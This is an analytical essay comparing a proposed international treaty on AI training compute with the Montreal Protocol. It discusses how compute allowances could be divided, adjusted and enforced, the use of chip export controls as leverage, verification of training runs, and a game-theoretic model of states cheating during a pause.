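A US president could promise China a limit and then be unable to impose it on American companies. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide property and constitutional claims. The Chinese government would presumably want to see the limit passed into US law before it made any cuts of its own.

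How compute is distributed within a country also matters. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, while DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. But if China put 10 of its 15 per cent into a single national project, that project would have at least as much compute as OpenAI. National shares would therefore be a poor guide to who was ahead, and a government with a small share would have a reason to merge its companies' efforts. Treaties have generally let each state decide how to distribute its share. An AI treaty might need to limit the largest project as well as the total.

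This also complicates trading. Suppose three American companies have 15, 10 and 5 units, and the government halves their allowances to 7.5, 5 and 2.5. The largest company could buy the other two companies' allowances and run a project as big as before, even though the national total had halved. CFC producers could trade safely because damage to the ozone layer depended only on the total released. With AI, both the danger and the military advantage may depend on how much compute one developer can use at once.

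Trading would still let a small company with a valuable use for compute buy it from a larger one with a less valuable use, and it would give companies that shut down old chips something to sell. Regulators could keep most of these benefits by limiting how much any single buyer could hold, or by letting companies trade allowances that cover serving customers but not those that cover training.

Transfers between states, which the Montreal Protocol allows for production limits, would be more dangerous. Under the equal division, the United States and China would each have 45 units and all other states would share 10. If American allies held those 10, they could transfer them to the United States, which would then have 55 units to China's 45 with no change in the world total. Each country would surely want a veto over transfers to the other.

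States could also evade a ban on transfers by renting compute abroad. An American laboratory, for example, could train a model over the internet in a data centre that counted against an ally's share. To prevent this, the treaty would have to count compute by who uses it, which is harder to observe than where the chips are.

### Changing the limit without new ratification

An AI limit would need changing much more often than a limit on CFCs. Suppose that each year, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a model of a given capability to a third. After two years, a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. To keep the most capable permitted model at the same level, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

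Governments could not realistically ratify a new treaty each time the thresholds needed to change. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change them after the agreement takes effect, under an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China. They argue that having few decision-makers makes the agreement quicker to adapt.

This resembles the Protocol's adjustments, except that no single country can block an adjustment under the Protocol. In a council of two, a majority requires both votes, so each leader can veto any change. Adding members would allow changes to pass without unanimity, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that either leader would let other countries cast the deciding vote.

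Plan A leaves the matter open. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make models learn on the job. American regulators think it too dangerous, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both countries ban it. The critique objects that states sign agreements largely to replace such bargaining with known procedures, and that neither government would want to expose its economy to the other without such procedures. The plan's author answered that even loosely structured talks would be better than the present situation, and invited better suggestions. That answer is fair but incomplete, because a government deciding whether to sign will want to know what happens when the talks fail.

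An AI ceiling could fall by default every year on a fixed schedule unless both leading states agreed otherwise, like the cut to 50 per cent in the original 1987 Protocol. A leading state that regretted the limit would then have to either persuade its rival to change the schedule or leave the treaty itself. Without the schedule, a deadlock would leave the ceiling where it was, and improving algorithms would gradually make it less restrictive.

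Withdrawal from an AI treaty would have to be slow enough for the other parties to react. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice, which was ample for chemicals that take decades to do their damage. In Gan's example, a follower needs at most 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so a state that began building on the day it gave notice might catch up by the time it was legally free to build. The treaty could keep the limits in force until the notice expired, but the other parties would still have to find out quickly if the departing state ignored them. American and Chinese researchers have started to work together on that problem, including Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

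## Whether chip controls could do the work of trade measures

Any limit on AI needs a way to deal with states that refuse it. The Montreal Protocol's parties stopped trading CFCs with states that had not joined. For AI, the obvious counterpart is to control the supply of chips, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model and very few companies can make them.

### The case for making chip access depend on joining

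*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Parties to that treaty may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fail to comply with international safeguards. Under Belfield's plan, an international agency would check how each state regulates its frontier AI developers. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed the check.

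The AI chip supply chain is unusually easy to control, and it is more concentrated than CFC production was. Belfield notes that each nuclear-related product under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the most concentrated steps. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need.

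Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners. This could begin with reports from only six companies. Governments would then audit a random sample of sellers and data centres, and require security features in new chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last stage.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains similar rules. Normally, parties could buy AI chips from one another but could not sell them to non-parties. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might otherwise join, build chip factories and then leave. Sales of other advanced chips to non-parties would also need permission, so a country outside the treaty could lose access to chips it uses for much more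 than AI.

An earlier proposal, made in 2023 by Robert Trager and colleagues, went further. It suggested that an international organisation certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. Members would refuse goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI had contributed to making them, and could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips. The first measure corresponds to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions on products, and the second to its trade bans on chemicals.

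### Whether an outsider would lose enough

In the ten-state game, a trade ban worked once enough states had joined. With chips, which states join matters more than how many. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together cut off almost anyone's supply, and a hundred other members would add little to the threat.

Suppose China gains 8 from full access to foreign chips and loses 5 by accepting a limit on its AI training. The table leaves out any benefit China gets from a safer world.

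| | China joins | China stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Members sell chips only to states that join | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0 |
| The same, but China can make 60% of the chips it wants | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4.8 |
| Foreign chips stay banned whether or not China joins | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 |

China joins only in the first case. With these numbers, the threat stops working once China can make more than three eighths of the chips it wants. The threat also fails, however severe the ban, if joining does not restore China's access.

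The United States would be harder still to pressure. American chip designers depend on factories and machines from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which could in principle threaten to cut off supplies. But all three rely on American military support, so the threat would hardly be credible. China would need some other way to hold the United States to a limit, such as threatening to resume its own AI development.

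Chip controls look more useful against smaller states. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. They resemble the small countries that depended on imported CFCs, although they might resent a rule that lets others decide who may have a powerful technology.

In addition to chip denial, Scher and colleagues' draft would let parties sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort, even in a state that had never joined. If that state had nuclear weapons, the threat would be either not credible or extremely dangerous.

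Chips do have one advantage over CFCs as a means of pressure. A country could store CFCs for years, but Belfield points out that AI chips soon become obsolete, so an outsider needs a constant supply to keep up. A treaty as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would weaken this advantage, because it would also ban research into faster and more efficient chips. If chips stopped improving, an outsider's old ones would remain competitive until they wore out.

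### What American export controls are for

The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and it has expanded these controls since October 2022. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls aim to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute needed for frontier models, whether for military or civilian use.

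The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier controls covered shipments to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies is exempt.

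The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. American-owned companies there are exempt if the required reports are filed.

The American rule's threshold for "significant" computing power equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run, in less than six weeks. The rule, which is aimed at much larger projects, would therefore not enforce that ceiling.

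The more important difference is what a state can do to regain access.

| | Who is cut off | How access returns | Does the supplier accept the limit too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Non-parties | Joining, or proving compliance | Yes |
| Belfield | States that fail the agency's check | Passing the check | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | Non-parties | Joining | Yes |
| US controls | Mainly Chinese companies | Individual licences | No |

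The American controls therefore resemble the last row of the earlier payoff table. A Chinese company cannot qualify for chips by limiting its training runs, nor can the Chinese government by joining a treaty. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lists continued American technology leadership among the objectives of the Bureau of Industry and Security. A treaty that equalised the two countries would conflict with that objective.

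Belfield answers the charge that his agreement is hostile to China by saying it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing controls do not. This is fair, but he also expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that those allies would keep finding new reasons to deny China access.

Changes in American policy would add to that suspicion. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would replace the Biden administration's chip rule, but did not formally withdraw it for another eighteen months. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reached data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the new rule for the Commerce Department.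 President Trump said some officials wanted to be friendly with China and others wanted a "blowup", and called both views acceptable. China could not safely give up AI development in return for chips if a change of policy in Washington might stop the supply.

### Whether denial speeds up Chinese production

South Korea expanded its CFC production while it was outside the Montreal Protocol, and China has a much stronger reason to expand its chip production. An export ban gives Chinese manufacturers customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. It also makes foreign supply look unreliable, which encourages the Chinese government to pay for domestic factories.

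However, China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before the American controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and gave the fund's third round 344 billion yuan in 2024, more than either earlier round. The increase fits the view that export controls speed up China's efforts to supply itself, but some increase was likely anyway as AI became more valuable. In 2025 Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the United States had just allowed to be sold to China again. They evidently valued independence enough to turn down some foreign chips.

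So far, China's extra effort to make its own chips has not replaced imports. Belfield judged in 2024 that the country was years, if not decades, from self-sufficiency. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that its emerging supply chain already made some notable chips. But Chinese companies were still training models in data centres in Malaysia and Thailand in 2026, which they would have had less reason to do if enough good chips had been available at home.

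The evidence suggests that denying China chips probably speeds up its own chip production, though nobody has measured by how much. It also suggests that China still wants more foreign computing power than it can get, so an offer of chips could still influence it, but probably less each year. A government that wanted to bargain with such an offer would have to make it before Chinese factories caught up.

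### AI services sold across borders

The Montreal Protocol's parties gave up on restricting electronics made with CFC solvents, partly because the finished goods contained no trace of the chemicals. AI services present the same difficulty, because a translated contract or a piece of software does not show how much compute went into training the model that produced it.

Trager and colleagues' import restriction would have to cover far more goods than the abandoned CFC measure. A car might contain no AI even though its maker used AI to design the engine, schedule the factory and answer customers. Officials could ask for a certificate, but they would again have to trust records kept in a country that had refused to join. Certifying the whole jurisdiction would avoid inspecting each product, but it would also punish companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

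Open models would be even harder to restrict. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could not feasibly stop people from using models already released this way. Their draft instead limits large modifications to existing models, because those require a lot of compute.

Restricting the services that members provide to outsiders is more practical. A cloud company manages accounts, takes payments and knows something about its customers, so it can refuse to serve an outsider. Scher and colleagues would initially let non-parties rent chips inside member states, because inspectors could monitor how the chips were used. If that proved too generous, members could end the rentals, or even refuse outsiders access to finished models. The new American rule shows that a government will try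 to regulate rented computing power, but the rule depends on data centres finding out who ultimately owns their customers.

### Finding violations without a shared atmosphere

Unlike CFC-11 production, a training run leaves no trace in the air, so verification has to start with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding existing ones that nobody has declared.

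Their paper and the draft by Scher and colleagues suggest the following picture of the main methods.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips are present and switched off | Available, though large-scale use would be new |
| Power and network measurements | Whether chips are training a model or serving users | Promising but still developing |
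| Repeating a declared computing job | Whether the owner described it truthfully | Proposed, with little experience at scale |
| Security features in chips | What chips are doing, without a permanent inspector | Perhaps two to five years for strong versions |
| Satellites and electricity records | Where large undeclared data centres are | Useful for large sites, unreliable for small ones |

Known chips look like the easiest part of verification, because inspectors could shut down a facility if they could not tell what it was doing. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that new chips can be tracked while so few factories make them. This suggests that verification is technically possible, but shutting down a commercial data centre would be expensive, and a government might refuse.

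Chip controls are weakest against undeclared chips. Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. But Scher and colleagues would require any group of more than 16 H100s to be monitored, and they admit that groups below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

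Better algorithms would make chip controls harder to enforce. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer who needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 for the same work in three years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as training. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and offering them asylum, since whistleblowers may reveal a project that satellites cannot detect.

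Under the proposed rules, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Each country could still use its own intelligence agencies, and a refusal would be suspicious, but that suspicion would be weaker evidence than an inspector's report.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Detection is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. The ozone layer could tolerate the years it took to notice the rise in CFC-11. In Gan's model, a country that cheats during a pause can catch up with its rival within a year, and that time shortens as growing stocks of chips speed up secret research.

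Gan turns this into a test of whether an agreement can last. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A successful cheat gets 3.2, while one caught in time ends up back in the race with 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

Monitors with less time need to work harder to reach 32 per cent. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating before it pays for monitoring, so it will refuse to pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

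| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months. The result is very sensitive to some of the inputs:

- If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until at least month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up.
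- If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation cannot begin.
- If a country needs two months to respond after discovering a violation, the limit falls to 10.9 months.
- If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, it also falls to 10.9 months.
- If both countries do the same safety research during the pause, and monitors verify it, cooperation can last 25.5 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these dates are not forecasts. The monitoring cost covers only resources, not the secrets that inspections might expose. The model also assumes that every reported violation is real, though a false alarm could restart the race.

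A 32 per cent chance of detection may also seem too low for a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, since a country that cheated would escape detection about two times in three. In the model, governments calmly weigh average outcomes and so decide not to cheat. Leaders who are desperate, or confident that they can hide a project, may cheat anyway.

The threat to resume development must also be credible. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with the scenario's much higher ones, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, so the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart the race. Safety research eventually makes a restart less dangerous, but at the basic monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A greater shared danger gives countries more reason to agree, but it can also make restarting the race too dangerous to use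 as a punishment for cheating.

Chip controls could slow the loss of response time. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, mainly so that no country could stockpile enough to break away quickly. This cap would resemble the Montreal Protocol's production limits more closely than anything in the American controls does.

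But using chips to reward China for joining would shorten the warning if it later cheated, because it would already have the extra compute. Placing the new chips in monitored data centres would help only while inspectors had access. Members could also offer China chips without the equipment to make them, as Scher and colleagues suggest, but China would then remain dependent on its rivals.

### Paying countries to join

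The Multilateral Fund paid developing countries to replace CFCs, so they could stop using the chemicals and still have refrigerators. An AI fund could offer access to approved models and monitored data centres. A country that wanted AI for its hospitals or schools would then have less reason to train its own frontier model.

Belfield's proposed international agency would promote access to AI as well as check safeguards. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest using security and access to AI infrastructure to attract members. This could be a good bargain for most countries, since they have no realistic prospect of building frontier models themselves.

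The sums need not be enormous for small countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the Multilateral Fund's latest three-year budget of $695 million would buy about 22,000 chips, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity. Those chips could support useful public services in many countries, but they are only about 0.1 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips.

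A supplier that provides access to a service also keeps control of it. A refrigerator factory that has converted from CFCs can keep running after a dispute with the donor, but a cloud company can close an account within minutes. Recipients would probably want guaranteed access for a fixed period, or data centres on their own territory. Suppliers would resist both if they feared a recipient might misuse the chips.

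Payments would be much less effective with the United States and China, because each would be giving up the chance to get ahead of the other. It may be more useful for them to offer each other verified safety research, which in Gan's model makes continued cooperation more valuable to both without changing how quickly a cheater could catch up.

### Whether ozone was an unusually easy problem

Sceptics can argue that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because the problem was easy, and that its trade measures merely helped a treaty that already suited the most powerful states. Sunstein's figures support this, since the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone. CFCs were also a small business compared with AI. Substitutes for them were on the way, whereas there is no substitute for the most capable model if the aim is to have a better one than a rival.

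The evidence of harm was also easier to agree on, because governments had chemical measurements and estimates of skin cancer deaths. Their evidence on the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe consists mostly of arguments and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Governments cannot tell from that figure how much danger a particular training limit would remove.

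One reply is that the ozone problem looks easier now than it did in 1986. Companies and several governments resisted at first, and negotiators made the problem easier by arranging trade bans, delays and payments. This is good evidence that success wasn't inevitable, but it answers the military objection less well, since no state feared that better refrigerants would give a rival a military advantage.

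A second reply is that AI may need fewer initial participants. Gan cites earlier research suggesting that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. If the United States and China agreed, they and their partners would control most of the compute and the main points in the supply chain. But with only two main players, either can wreck the agreement, whereas the ozone treaty could begin without most of its eventual members.

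Arms control offers better evidence that military rivals can accept limits. Scher and colleagues point to the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove thousands of nuclear warheads from service and accepted hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learned how a data centre was protected might help an enemy attack it.

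The closest precedent for dividing a total among military rivals may be the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. It gave the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, and the parties scrapped dozens of large warships to comply. Japan later demanded a share equal to the other two, then gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.
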